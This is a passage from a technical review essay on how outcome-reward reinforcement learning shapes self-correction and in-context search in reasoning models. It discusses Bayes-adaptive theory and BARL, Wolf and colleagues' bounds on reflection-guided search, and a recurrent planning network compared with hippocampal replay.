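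Suppose the answer to a training problem is 42. A policy that goes straight to 42 earns the full reward of 1, and a policy that first gets 36, notices the mistake and corrects it earns the same. Likewise, the lever-puller whose left lever always paid had no need to try the other lever. Zhang and colleagues show in Theorem 4.1 that, in general, the best ordinary policy never needs to make a mistake and then correct it. In the words of the revised abstract, such a policy "has no incentive to enrich identical states with additional context".

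The theorem describes the end point of training, and a model may behave very differently before it gets there. A model that can't yet produce 42 directly might be right 30 per cent of the time if it answers at once and 50 per cent of the time if it tries, checks and tries again. Outcome reward would then favour the second habit. The small policy in the *e3* experiments went through both stages, as its runs became longer and then shorter. Even if reflection isn't required, outcome reward doesn't necessarily discourage it. If the reward doesn't penalise length, a corrected answer and a direct one receive the same reward.

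### Acting on a belief about the answer

A Bayes-adaptive policy acts under uncertainty about which MDP it is in. It starts with a probability for each possible MDP, called the prior, and updates these probabilities after each observation. It chooses actions to maximize expected total reward, including the reward it can gain later from what it learns. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this with a racing car on a track of unknown slipperiness. A driver who doesn't know how slippery the track is does best by first driving and braking a few times to find out, although this takes time and a driver who already knew would do better.

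Zhang and colleagues give an example with four equally likely answers. A policy that commits to one of them earns 1/4 on average. A policy that tries the answers in turn, ruling out each one that earns nothing, earns 1 if it has time for four attempts. They state in Theorem 4.2 that on some families of problems the Bayes-adaptive policy's advantage can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

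Ruling out answers one at a time can't produce a gap that large. If each attempt tests one answer and the feedback is only right or wrong, k attempts can multiply the chance of success by at most k. With 1,024 equally likely answers, ten attempts raise the chance from about 0.1 per cent to about 1 per cent. An exponential gain requires feedback that rules out many answers at once, for example by showing that the first step of a solution is wrong.

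*ECHO* (2026), which trains language agents to gather evidence over several turns, gives a simple example with such feedback. Each observation reveals the value the agent needs for its next action. An agent that uses its observations always succeeds, but one that knows only the turn number must guess. With two equally likely values at each of ten turns, the guesser would succeed on average once in 1,024 attempts.

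### The missing rewards in a chain of thought

*Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) explains that a language model's current state includes the whole chain of thought so far, so even a "Markovian" policy can condition on every failed attempt. Language models therefore aren't memoryless in the way Theorem 4.1 may suggest.

Zhang and colleagues deal with this in a footnote. A Bayes-adaptive policy uses a history that includes the rewards it has received, but the text contains only the tokens. If the model wrote 36 in its chain of thought, the text doesn't record that 36 earned no reward.

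This is correct, but it limits where Theorem 4.2 applies. The proof assumes that the policy sees rewards while it searches, and a deployed model sees none. With four candidates and no feedback, the Bayes-adaptive policy cannot rule out any of them, and its chance of a correct final answer falls back to 1/4. To recover the advantage, the model has to supply the missing rewards by checking its own work.

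How much it recovers depends on how accurate the checks are, as in the pᵏ model. Suppose a model goes through the four candidates in random order and stops at the first one it accepts. If it always accepts the right answer but also has a one-in-four chance of accepting each wrong one it checks, it is right 68 per cent of the time.

Setlur and colleagues had already described reasoning as belief revision without outside rewards. In their account, a model's weights and the problem together imply a probability distribution over solutions, and each episode refines it. Conditioning on the text already written is a practical way for a network of fixed size to represent these probabilities, so the model doesn't have to store them anywhere. The belief is therefore implicit and may be bad.

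Recent models can revise beliefs reasonably well when the evidence comes from outside the model. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compared language models' probabilities with the exact Bayesian ones after a series of experiments. Letting the models reason brought their probabilities substantially closer to the exact values, for simple problems and sequences of up to ten data points. The paper still recommends keeping a written belief state, partly to keep the model coherent across conversations and partly so that people can inspect that state.

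A model that reasons without tools has a harder task because it produces both the hypothesis and the evidence against it, so a single misunderstanding can corrupt both. *ECHO* makes the same distinction between its own setting and that of Zhang and colleagues, where belief updates happen inside a generated reasoning trace. A Bayes-adaptive reasoner must update well on experimental data, but doing so doesn't show that a model can judge its own algebra.

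### Problems with answers the model hasn't learned

Theorem 4.1 applies only when the answers are known, as they are in a training set but not for a new problem. The zookeeper who could misread the map of an unfamiliar zoo illustrated this point informally. Ghosh and colleagues formalized it with the epistemic POMDP. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), part of the state is hidden from the agent. In an epistemic POMDP, it is hidden because the agent's knowledge is limited.

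Many different MDPs are compatible with everything an agent saw in training, and each has a probability given that experience. In the imagined problem, each test episode draws one of these MDPs according to those probabilities, and the agent isn't told which. Ghosh and colleagues proved that, if the prior is right, a policy's average reward in this problem equals its expected reward on new cases. The best policy for this problem therefore also generalises best. It usually needs memory, because earlier events in an episode are evidence about which MDP the agent is in.

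In their clothing experiment, where an agent guesses the label of a picture until it is right, each possible MDP is a different way of labelling pictures. The best policy eliminates labels one at a time, starting with the most likely. If the agent can't remember its guesses, it should guess at random, with probabilities proportional to the square root of each label's probability of being correct. If a picture is a shirt with probability 0.8 and a coat with probability 0.2, elimination needs 1.2 guesses on average. The best memoryless policy guesses "shirt" two times out of three and needs 1.8 on average. A policy that always guesses "shirt" never succeeds if the picture is a coat.

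Ghosh and colleagues also proved that the best action under uncertainty can be a poor choice in each of the possible MDPs. Checking an answer is one such action, because whatever the right answer is, the check is unnecessary for someone who knows it but may be wise for someone who doesn't. So Theorem 4.1 can hold for each training problem separately even when the best policy for unfamiliar problems includes many checks and corrections.

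Xiang and colleagues apply this argument to reasoning models. A new prompt leaves the model uncertain about the reward function, which turns the fully observed problem into a partially observed one. They then assume that meta-RL suits such problems better than ordinary reinforcement learning does. This assumption is about training and doesn't follow from the epistemic POMDP.

Ghosh and colleagues found in experiments that ordinary reinforcement learning often fails to reach the policy that generalises best, which supports part of the objection. When they trained an agent with PPO on 50 levels of a maze game, its score on new levels fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it had started from. Their method, LEEP, avoided this decline. It trains several policies on overlapping samples of the levels and penalises each for departing from their combination. With 200 training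 levels, LEEP beat PPO on three of four games and matched it on the fourth. But its derivation assumes memoryless policies, so these results are better evidence that hedging between actions helps than that an inner loop does.

A full answer to Zhang and colleagues also has to explain how outcome reward could lead to a reflective policy that ordinary training tends to miss. Setlur and colleagues suggest one route, which is to train on more problems than the model can memorise. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training came close to this, since the model saw each question only once or twice. The first time the model sees a question, reinforcement can't yet have taught it the answer, so the reward measures success on an unfamiliar problem, unless the model remembers something relevant from pretraining. If trying answers and checking them raises that success, training will strengthen this behaviour. The objection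 is much stronger when training repeats a small set of problems many times.

Setlur and colleagues mention that extra text might also help because a model may be too limited to fit its training problems at all. For example, more training data can teach a model how to multiply two five-digit numbers, but the model may still be unable to produce the product in one step. More data doesn't remove uncertainty that comes from limited computation, but handling that uncertainty requires a long calculation at least as often as it requires making a mistake and correcting it.

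One experiment fits neither side well. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) trained a model repeatedly on a single problem. The words "rethink", "recheck" and "recalculate" became more frequent on test problems, especially after about step 1,250, when the model had already overfitted its training problem. If memorisation removed the use for reflection, they should have become rarer. In a comparison run with about 1,200 problems, the same words became slightly rarer, though they should have become more frequent if more problems encourage more reflection.

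The base model already used such words on the test problems, so the experiment concerns how often the model used them, not why it started using them. The cause of the late increase is also uncertain. Under GRPO, the outcome reward has no effect once every sample is right, so the increase must have come from occasional failures or from other terms in the training objective. The increase counts against a simple prediction that memorising models stop reflecting, but is weak evidence that outcome reward taught the model to reflect.

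### How BARL puts uncertainty into training

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called BARL, for Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning. It trains the model as if the answer to each problem were still uncertain. The algorithm takes a set of candidate answers and treats each as a hypothesis, namely an MDP in which that candidate is the right answer. At each point in a chain of thought, it gives every hypothesis a weight:

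weight of hypothesis i ∝ bᵢ × exp(−β × mismatchᵢ)

Here bᵢ is the model's own belief in candidate i. The mismatch is the total difference between the rewards the hypothesis predicts for the steps so far and the rewards observed, and β sets how heavily the mismatch counts against the hypothesis. The algorithm values the next step by averaging its value across all the hypotheses with these weights.

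With four equally plausible candidates, each has a weight of 0.25 after rescaling. Suppose the model pursues the first and observes a reward of 0 where that hypothesis predicted 1. If β is 2, the first candidate's weight drops to about 0.04 and each of the others rises to about 0.32. Continuing with the first candidate is now worth little compared with switching to another. Zhang and colleagues describe the resulting behaviour as stitching strategies together and switching between them based on what the model has observed.

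BARL can thus give credit for pursuing a plausible answer that later turns out to be wrong, whereas a plain outcome reward does so only if the same response eventually succeeds. But training may also encourage detours that a more capable model wouldn't need. The observed rewards are also available only in training, where the algorithm has access to the known answer. The finished model has to detect from its own text when a strategy has failed, so it still depends on self-verification, even if BARL teaches it when to switch.

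Zhang and colleagues first tested the idea on a task where the prompt is a single token, 0, 1 or 2, and the model has to write it three times in a row within 29 tokens. The shortest sequence containing all 27 possible triplets is 29 tokens long, so a policy that searches systematically can always succeed. The training prompts were 0 and 1, and the test prompt was 2. Conventional reinforcement learning solved the training prompts but didn't generalise to the test prompt, while the Bayes-adaptive method did. It learned even better when its hypotheses included only triplets of a repeated token, since the sequence 000111222 then covers every possibility in nine tokens.

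The task demonstrates the memorisation objection clearly because two prompts are very easy to memorise. It is less informative about reasoning models because the required triplet counts wherever it appears, so the model doesn't need to recognise that it has succeeded. The test prompt was also a token never used as a prompt in training, so a conventional policy had little basis for learning the rule of copying the prompt.

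The main tests, on competition and school mathematics, compared BARL with GRPO and the progress reward on two Qwen2.5-Math models and R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The average accuracies of GRPO and the progress reward were within 1.2 points of each other on every model. Zhang and colleagues report that BARL was more accurate than conventional reinforcement learning and used tokens more efficiently.

The progress reward is a more useful comparison than GRPO because it also gives credit for intermediate steps, whereas an advantage over GRPO could come from more detailed feedback of any kind. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the belief weights, since the two methods also differ in how they value a step. The short token limit also leaves little room for the repeated elimination that gives Bayes-adaptive policies their largest theoretical advantage.

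BARL needed up to 39 per cent fewer tokens than the progress reward, up to 50 per cent fewer than GRPO and over 90 per cent fewer than the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. These are the largest savings, not averages over all the tests. The model may be abandoning bad strategies sooner, or it may be choosing a better strategy at the start and so have less need to switch.

### More reflection without more accuracy

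Zhang and colleagues found no strong relation between a model's accuracy and how often it reflected. They attribute BARL's results to more effective exploration, in which the tokens used to try an alternative are more likely to help, rather than to more frequent reflection. This fits their theory, since a Bayes-adaptive policy reflects only when the expected benefit justifies it, and a model that is already confident should answer. But it also means that how often a model reflects isn't evidence that training produced such a policy.

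Reflections in training data may also improve a model's first answer. *First Try Matters* cut chains of thought after a chosen number of reflections, made a separate training set for each number, and trained models on these sets by imitation. Models trained on chains with more reflections gave longer responses and were more accurate. Their first answers were also more accurate, and took about the same number of tokens to reach. The paper suggests that this is because reflections expose a model to a wider range of approaches during training.

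That would benefit the outer loop. The model would learn from worked alternatives and then need them less, much as the optimal policy in Theorem 4.1 gains nothing from correction once the answer is known. Those models learned by imitation rather than from outcome reward, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem directly. But it does show that reflective training text can raise accuracy even when the finished model rarely changes its answer.

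## When search within one context beats independent attempts

A second attempt inside one chain of thought takes about as many tokens as a fresh attempt in a new one, so it is more useful only if the model uses what went wrong the first time. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) gives conditions under which in-context search, where failed attempts stay in the context, beats independent sampling, where the model starts again each time. In this theory, each failure can change the distribution from which the next attempt is drawn, whereas the pᵏ model from the *e3* experiments used the same distribution for every attempt. The benefit depends mainly on how early in a failed attempt the model can locate its mistake.

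### A prior, a reflection and a penalty

Wolf and colleagues divide a solution into steps, each a meaningful piece of reasoning rather than a single token. The prior is the probability that the base model gives each possible next step. A solution has at most n steps, with at most W options at each. After any correct beginning, the base model continues correctly with probability at least γ. If the probability of a correct step is at most p, an n-step solution is correct with probability at most pⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows.

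After a failed attempt, a reflection marks one step as faulty. The most useful step to mark is the first wrong one, meaning the first after which no continuation leads to a correct solution. Marking it counts against every continuation from that step, whereas marking a later step counts against only a small part of them. Wolf and colleagues assume that once a mistake has spoiled m attempts, reflections mark it with probability at least r. Otherwise they mark a later wrong step in the same attempt.

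Each mark makes the step less likely in later attempts:

score of step a after beginning h = base score − η × (number of marks on a after h)

The scores are logits, which the model turns into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum, so each mark multiplies the odds of the step by e^(−η). With η at 0.85, a step that starts at 50 per cent falls to 30 per cent after one mark, 15 after two and 7 after three. Because the weights stay fixed throughout, the formula could describe the inner loop. The probabilities change as beliefs do in a Bayes-adaptive policy, but in response to the model's own reflections instead of rewards. Wolf and colleagues suppose that conditioning on the earlier text has roughly this effect, so no part of the network has to count marks explicitly.

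They also assume that the model never resumes from a beginning that contains a marked step, and that it stops searching when it produces a correct solution. Stopping at the right moment depends on the verification-generation gap, which the theory largely assumes.

### Twenty steps with two options each

Suppose a solution has twenty steps, each with two equally likely options, one of them right. About one in a million independent attempts will succeed.

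Now suppose each reflection identifies the first wrong step and the model never repeats that step. Each failure then reveals the right option for one of the twenty choices, so the model fails at most twenty times before it succeeds. It fails ten times on average, because it gets half of the choices right the first time.

The result is very different if reflections can mark only faults in the second half. A wrong first step leads to 1,024 possible wrong steps at position eleven, and each failed attempt can rule out at most one of them. The first step is therefore no more likely to be right than at the start until at least 1,024 attempts have failed. Wolf and colleagues prove in Proposition 4.1 that, in general, the first step does not improve for 2^(n/2) attempts.

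Their proposition concerns only the first step, so it doesn't establish their conclusion that late reflection gives no asymptotic advantage over independent sampling. In the example, a model with late reflections has to get the first ten steps right by luck, but it can still learn the other ten from its failures. The table gives the average number of attempts up to and including the first success when reflections mark the first wrong step from a given position onwards.

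| Earliest step a reflection can mark | Average attempts |
|---|---|
| Step 1 | 11 |
| Step 6 | 272 |
| Step 11 | 6,144 |
| Step 16 | 114,688 |
| None (independent attempts) | 1,048,576 |

Reflections that find errors only in the second half of a solution reduce the number of attempts from a million to about six thousand. That number still grows exponentially with solution length, though with a smaller exponent. The growth is no longer exponential if reflections also find errors in the first half.

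### The polynomial bound

Theorem 4.3 covers the case where reflections are unreliable and a mark only discourages a step. With probability at least 1 − δ, a correct solution appears within a number of attempts of the order of:

nWm + (nW / rη) × log(1/γ) + (1/r²) × log(1/δ)

The bound leaves out constants and some smaller logarithmic factors. The proof counts the steps by which an attempt can leave the correct path. There are at most nW of them, and each must be marked roughly log(1/γ)/η times before the model practically stops taking it. Reflections find the first wrong step only a fraction r of the time, which multiplies the number of attempts needed by 1/r. The first term covers the failures before reflections become reliable, and the last term allows for bad luck.

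The number of attempts thus grows polynomially with the length of the solution, while independent sampling needs exponentially many. The logarithmic dependence on γ also reduces the attempts needed at a single step. Suppose the right step has a one in a thousand chance of being chosen, and the only alternative is a tempting wrong step. Independent sampling needs about a thousand tries to find the right step, but with η = 1, seven marks on the alternative make the two about equally likely.

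However, the bound is useful only if W is manageable. A proof can continue in countless ways, and the rule treats them as unrelated, so a mark against induction on one variable doesn't make induction on another less likely. A model that generalised from one failure to similar ideas would need fewer attempts than the bound allows, but one that kept producing new variants of the same bad idea could satisfy every assumption and still search for an impractically long time.

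Wolf and colleagues extend the theorem to two kinds of imperfect reflection. If reflections mark a step that comes up to D places after the first wrong one, the main term grows by a factor of 1 + W + … + W^D, which is 15 for two options (W = 2) and a delay of three (D = 3). This result also requires reflections to move back to a step once they have marked everything that follows it. If reflections sometimes mark correct steps as wrong, but at most d times each, the bound grows only in proportion to d.

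Wolf and colleagues also considered praise, which raises the score of a step that looks right. Proposition 4.2 states that praising a wrong step after a correct beginning always lowers the chance of success. With two equally likely options and η at 0.85, praising the wrong step once reduces the probability of the right one from 50 to 30 per cent. They infer that ruling out wrong steps is more robust than reinforcing right ones, but the proposition doesn't show this asymmetry, because blaming the right step in the same example also reduces its probability to 30 per cent. The better argument for their conclusion is that a model can't confirm that a step is right without solving the rest of the problem. One of their theorems also shows that search can tolerate some false blame, and they prove nothing comparable for praise.

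### Removing the failed attempts

The theory builds on *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2025), which proposed a "Diligent Learner" that abandons failed branches and returns to an earlier point. In one example, the solver must prove that no positive integers a, b and c without common factors satisfy a² + b² = 6c². It first compares the sizes of the numbers and gets stuck when c is the smallest. It returns to the start and tries remainders on division by 2, but finds no contradiction because a and b could both be odd. Division by 3 works, because the left side leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 and the right side leaves 0.

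Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that a model can learn such problems from correct solutions and a reliable validator if it meets two conditions. It must be able to learn to produce a correct next step with some fixed probability γ and, after a long enough wrong chain, to return to the last correct point. Returning there amounts to locating the first wrong step, which is as important in this theory as in that of Wolf and colleagues.

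The theories differ in what happens to a failed branch. In the Diligent Learner, it leaves the context, and if nothing else records it, the model may take the same wrong step again. In the twenty-step example, a model that always returned to the last correct point but forgot its failures would fail twenty times on average instead of ten. The difference is much larger when the model strongly prefers a wrong step. If the right step has a one in a thousand chance, a model that forgets its failures needs about a thousand tries to find it. If there is only one wrong alternative and each failure is marked against it, the two steps become equally likely after about seven failures.

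This matters because γ may change as a solution gets longer. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Building as a Path to "Superintelligence"*, measured γ on logic problems that become harder with each step. It fell faster than linearly with depth in small models, and less severely in frontier models. If γ shrank exponentially with depth, the work needed by a search that doesn't remember its failures would grow exponentially too, while the log(1/γ) in Theorem 4.3 would grow only linearly. Keeping failures in the context could therefore compensate for a weak prior, provided that reflections still worked at that depth.

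In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) tested a compromise by training small Qwen models to continue, finish or backtrack, using searches labelled by an exact checker. When a model backtracks, the software deletes the failed branch but can leave a short trace that summarises the branch and gives the checker's reason for rejecting it. On 4×4 Sudoku, models with traces solved notably more puzzles than models without them. The best model with traces solved 82 per cent of puzzles of mixed difficulty, compared with 65 per cent for a model trained only on correct solutions. The benefit of traces supports keeping a record of failures, but the traces also include a verdict from outside the model, which an ordinary chain of thought doesn't have.

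Beresnev and colleagues also measured how often a model backtracked to exactly the last correct point, a practical measure of early localisation. The table compares two tasks. In the hidden graph, a model looks for a path while seeing only the exits from its current position. Blocksworld is a planning puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks.

| Task | Backtracks to the last correct point | Solved | Solved after training on correct solutions only |
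|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden graph | 47.7% | 76.5% | 3.8% |
| Blocksworld | 14.4% | 50.4% | 29.4% |

The gain was larger where localisation was better, as the theory would predict, although the tasks differ in many other ways. On Sudoku, extra training on failed branches made backtracking more accurate but usually lowered the share of puzzles solved by the models that had alternated between training and search. A model that returns to the right place still has to find a better continuation.

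### Whether training would produce the rule

Wolf and colleagues give two reasons to think that a model could learn the penalty rule. The first is that it could imitate a search procedure that already meets the bound, if one exists. A model that imitates the procedure's transcripts closely enough will solve nearly as many problems, and the number of transcripts it needs grows polynomially, roughly as n²W². Kumar and colleagues found that models trained on examples of correction failed when their own mistakes differed from those in the examples. The result from Wolf and colleagues requires imitation so exact that the model's own transcripts hardly differ from the examples.

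The stated condition is too strict, however. It requires the model's average log loss, a measure of how poorly it predicts each step in the transcripts, to be close to zero. No model can achieve this if the search it imitates chooses at random between equally good options. The natural fix would be to measure only the loss above the unavoidable minimum.

The other reason concerns reinforcement with verifiable rewards, the outcome-reward training used for reasoning models. Wolf and colleagues imagine training that adds one attempt at a time. The policy for the attempts so far is fixed, each failed attempt has a reflection, and the task is to choose the best policy for the next attempt. A mark is correct with probability r, which must now exceed one half, and it gives information only about the step it marks. Theorem 5.2 states that the best policy is the penalty rule with:

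η = log(r / (1 − r))

If marks are correct 70 per cent of the time, η is 0.85, the value in the earlier example. The result is Bayes' rule applied to the assumed reflections. A step's probability falls from 50 to 30 per cent after a mark against it, because such a mark is wrong 30 per cent of the time.

The theorem holds earlier attempts fixed and optimises the next one, while GRPO, as developers run it, updates every token of a response together. GRPO also has to train the model to produce useful reflections, which the theorem assumes are given. The theorem doesn't include gradients, groups of samples or token limits, so it doesn't show that training would move towards the optimum.

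The objectives also differ. Wolf and colleagues maximise the expected logarithm of the probability given to the correct solution. Suppose the model has one attempt left after some reflections, and one solution has a 60 per cent chance of being right and another has a 40 per cent chance. The logarithmic objective favours choosing them with those probabilities, which succeeds 52 per cent of the time. Average outcome reward favours always choosing the first, which succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model the full training dynamics, and say they chose the abstraction because chains of thought tend to lengthen during training, as if the model were adding attempts.

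*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) analyses the training itself, on a much simpler problem. A model walks through a graph in which a fork leads to W branches, with the target at the end of one of them. Each branch contains K pairs of points, and L parallel edges join the two points in each pair. A model in the wrong branch has to walk back to the fork. Each time it crosses a pair on the way, it reaches a point where L edges lead back across the pair and only one leads on towards the fork.

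Shortest paths contain no dead ends, so a model trained on them doesn't learn to backtrack. In a graph with W branches, K pairs in each branch and L parallel edges, its expected time to reach a target grows as W × L^K. Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward and a length penalty teaches the model to keep backtracking, and the expected time then grows only as W × K. With W = 3, K = 3 and L = 5, the two values are 375 and 9, ignoring constant factors.

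Wei and Kim therefore show that a policy gradient can teach backtracking without any examples of it. But their model chooses each move from its current edge and direction alone. It keeps no record of failed branches, so it may re-enter one when it returns to the fork, and it can't learn the penalty rule. The training signal also comes from the length penalty, because a walk ends only at its target and always reaches it eventually on this graph, which makes the outcome reward the same for every walk. Wei and Kim expect a limit on length to have a similar effect but don't prove it.

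### Injected errors and AIME 2025

To test whether models can locate early mistakes, Wolf and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct arithmetic chains and solutions to linear equations. Each contained one wrong calculation, and the later steps correctly carried its result forward. When asked for the earliest error, the model named the exact step in an appreciable share of cases, and a small share of its answers pointed to later steps.

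This experiment tests the theory's central assumption directly, but under easy conditions, because the model knew there was an error and could find it by repeating the calculations. In the theory, a valid step also counts as wrong if it leads nowhere, like taking remainders on division by 2 in the proof above. A model can recognise that as the first wrong step only by judging that nothing useful follows from it, and the experiment doesn't measure that ability.

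Wolf and colleagues then sampled chains of thought of up to 16,000 tokens on AIME 2025 from two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They estimated the chance of success from forced answers, as Qu and colleagues had done for MRT, and sampled 100 such answers about every 1,000 tokens. In chains that ended correctly, the chance usually rose towards 100 per cent in several stages, with some reversals. In chains that failed, it stayed low and fluctuated. Most changes in the chance between one self-correction and the next were small, some were negative and a few were large gains.

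They also let a model answer, added "Wait", allowed 100 or 1,000 tokens of reflection and asked for another answer. In some cases, the model's chance of answering correctly rose from below 5 per cent (no correct answers in 20 samples) to nearly 100 per cent within a few rounds. In others, it stayed the same or fell.

These results agree with the theory but barely test it. When a chain reaches a correct answer, its chance of success will normally be high by the end however the model got there, so a straightforward derivation would produce a similar rising curve. The large jumps show that further text can change the answer, but not that the model had become less likely to repeat a step it had rejected. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that the added text may simply contain more reasoning. They tested the predicted difference between early and late localisation only on artificial search trees,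 with the penalty rule built in. In those tests, early marks made search far more efficient than independent sampling, but when marks were confined to the second half, the amount of search needed was still exponential. Setlur and colleagues came closer to testing the rule in a language model when they found that training on Countdown made a model less likely to repeat its latest attempt.

Counting reasoning loops comes closest to testing how real models treat rejected steps. In a loop, a model repeatedly resumes from a beginning it has already rejected, which breaks one of the assumptions. The table gives the share of failed AIME 2025 chains with loops, for models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, while nucleus sampling draws at random from the most likely ones.

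| Model size | Greedy decoding | Nucleus sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 83% | 48% |
| 7 billion | 52% | 38% |
| 14 billion | 44% | 28% |

Wolf and colleagues treat the absence of loops as an idealisation and describe looping as a major cause of failure. The counts cover only failed chains, so they don't show how often successful chains loop or whether the loops caused the failures. The models are distilled, so the figures are also weak evidence about what reinforcement teaches. Loops were less common in larger models, but the largest still returned to rejected beginnings in more than a quarter of its failures.

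## The reasoning model and the prefrontal learner compared

Reasoning models and the prefrontal network of Wang and colleagues both adapt to a new task without changing their weights, and reinforcement over many tasks has shaped how they do it. They differ in most other respects, but only some of these differences weaken the analogy.

| | Prefrontal network | Reasoning model | Effect on the analogy |
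|---|---|---|---|
| Outer signal | A reward prediction error at each moment | A score for a whole answer, relative to its group | Changes details |
| What the outer loop changes | The connections of a small recurrent network | The weights of a large language model | Changes details |
| Where the inner loop keeps its state | Recurrent activity | The text written so far | Changes details |
| Feedback during a task | Observed rewards | The model's own checks | Weakens it most |
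| Range of tasks | Variants of one experiment | Many kinds of problem | Weakens predictions about what the inner loop will learn |
| Learned before reinforcement | Nothing | Most of the model's knowledge and some habits of search | Weakens it as an account of where search comes from |

### The outer loops

Both outer signals reinforce doing better than expected, since GRPO's group average serves the same purpose as the prefrontal network's value estimate. But the prefrontal network revises its estimate during a task, so a discovery halfway through can raise its prediction error at that moment. GRPO uses the same average for every token in a response, which makes learning noisier without changing the objective. PPO is closer to the dopamine theory because it predicts the reward from the text so far.

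Researchers still dispute which part of the brain learns from dopamine. In the rival model of Blanco-Pozo and colleagues, the recurrent network learns by predicting observations, and dopamine trains only the choice of actions. A reasoning model partly resembles this because its base model also learned by prediction, but reinforcement then changes the same weights. If the rival model is right about the brain, the analogy would still hold in another form, in which reward teaches an animal how to use a predictive network it already has.

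A more important difference is what each model could do before reinforcement. Wang and colleagues' network started from random weights, whereas DeepSeek-V3-Base already wrote "Wait" and tried again. Watching a reasoning model adapt with its weights frozen therefore can't show what reinforcement contributed, unless researchers give the base model the same test. In this respect, a reasoning model is closer to a real animal than to the simulated network, because Harlow's monkeys could already see, reach and remember when they arrived in the laboratory.

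The simulations also trained each network on variants of a single experiment, and the network learned what those variants shared, such as two payoff probabilities that always added up to 1. Algebra problems and programming problems share much less, and the prefrontal theory gives little guidance about which procedure training on a mixture of them should produce.

### Memory and feedback in the inner loop

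The prefrontal network has to compress its history into the activity of 48 units, while a chain of thought can run to tens of thousands of tokens, all of which stay available. A language model also computes internal results at every token and reuses them later, but these depend only on the text and the weights, so a fresh copy of the model could reconstruct them by reading the same text. A disadvantage of keeping all the text is that a mistake stays in the context after the reasoning model corrects it, whereas a recurrent network can overwrite an outdated estimate. Either kind of memory can hold the record of past attempts that an inner loop needs.

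Feedback is a more serious difference. When a lever gives a reward, the network doesn't have to judge whether its choice was right, whereas a reasoning model without tools has to check its own answers. MR-Search narrows the gap by retrieving documents, but it isn't told along the way whether its answers are right. The animals in experiments on Wang and colleagues' theory saw their rewards as they went, so those experiments provide no evidence that an inner loop can correct itself without new observations. A closer comparison needs a model of the brain that improves its choices by thinking.

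### A network that learns when to imagine a route

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) built such a model in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*. It extends the prefrontal theory to a maze on a 4 × 4 grid, where a player who leaves by one edge reappears at the opposite one. Each episode lasts 20 seconds and has a new arrangement of walls and a hidden goal. When the player finds the goal, it collects a reward and is moved to a random location. It then has to find its way back to the goal, and it repeats this as many times as it can before the episode ends.

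The network has 100 recurrent units. Its inputs are its location, the walls, the elapsed time, and its last action and reward. At each step it can move, which takes 400 milliseconds, or perform a "rollout", which takes 120. In a rollout, the network imagines up to eight moves. It samples each move from its own policy, predicts where the move would lead, and stops early if it imagines reaching the goal. It then returns to its real situation and receives two additional inputs, the list of imagined moves and whether it predicted that they would reach the goal.

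A rollout uses time for computation, as a chain of thought does, and gives the network no new information about the maze. Three rollouts take almost as long as one real move, so imagining more routes leaves less time for collecting rewards.

Jensen and colleagues trained the network on 8 million episodes, using a policy gradient for total reward and a separate objective for the accuracy of its predictions, and then froze the weights. They sampled the episodes from about 270 million possible mazes, so most of the mazes in later tests were new. They had built in the ability to imagine a route but had not specified when to use it. The trained network imagined a route on about 30 per cent of its steps.

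Jensen and colleagues tested what the rollouts contributed by forcing the network to perform a set number of them before returning to a goal it had just found. The more rollouts it performed, up to at least 15, the fewer moves it needed. The improvement was much smaller when they withheld the results of the rollouts but let the recurrent network run for just as many steps. The network also collected fewer rewards when they banned rollouts or moved the same number of rollouts to random times. It had therefore learned both to use the results of rollouts and to choose useful times to perform them.

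They also compared successful and unsuccessful rollouts that started from exactly the same situation. The network was more likely to make the first move it had imagined after a rollout that reached the goal, and less likely to after one that failed. Wolf and colleagues assume a similar change in their theory of in-context search. Here the change occurred with the network's weights fixed and without any outside feedback on the imagined route. However, the network had a much easier task than checking a proof, because it could see the walls and had been trained directly to predict the result of each move.

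Smaller networks often performed more rollouts than larger ones, and networks of every size relied on them less as training went on. This agrees with the Bayes-adaptive objection to outcome reward, which is that a policy that has already learned the answer does not need to search. Jensen and colleagues suggest that animals spend time planning mainly because they could never get enough experience to learn an immediate response to every situation.

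### Human thinking times and replay in rats

Jensen and colleagues also had 94 people play the maze game online. They estimated how long a person thought before each move by subtracting the time needed to see and act from the response time. They measured this delay in episodes that displayed the best route. People thought longer when they were further from the goal and before their first move from a new location. The networks performed more rollouts in the same situations.

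The model is much better at explaining why thinking time should vary as it does than at predicting the pause before an individual move. When Jensen and colleagues made the networks follow each person's path, the correlation between a network's probability of a rollout and the person's thinking time was 0.186. Distance to the goal alone correlated more strongly with thinking time, at 0.272. After they accounted for distance, the correlation with rollouts was 0.070, which is above chance but amounts to only about half a per cent of the variance.

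People also seem to adjust how much they think to how useful thinking is outside this maze. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) found, in more than 12 million online games, that players thought longer in positions where more computation helped more, and that this relationship was stronger in better players.

Jensen and colleagues looked for evidence in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation. When a rat pauses, neurons there sometimes fire in the order they would if the rat were running along a path, a pattern called replay. In the model, the recurrent network stands for the prefrontal cortex, and the predictions it uses to simulate routes stand for the hippocampus. Jensen and colleagues reanalysed recordings from rats that had to alternate between a "home" location in a maze and unpredictable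 locations.

The replayed paths crossed walls less often than expected by chance and passed through the home location more often. If a replayed path led home, the rat's next move was more likely to match the first step of the replay. This difference disappeared on trips to the unpredictable location, where the rat couldn't know which replays were successful. When a rat produced several replays in a row before setting off for home, the later ones were more likely to reach it, as we would expect if each replay improved the rat's plan.

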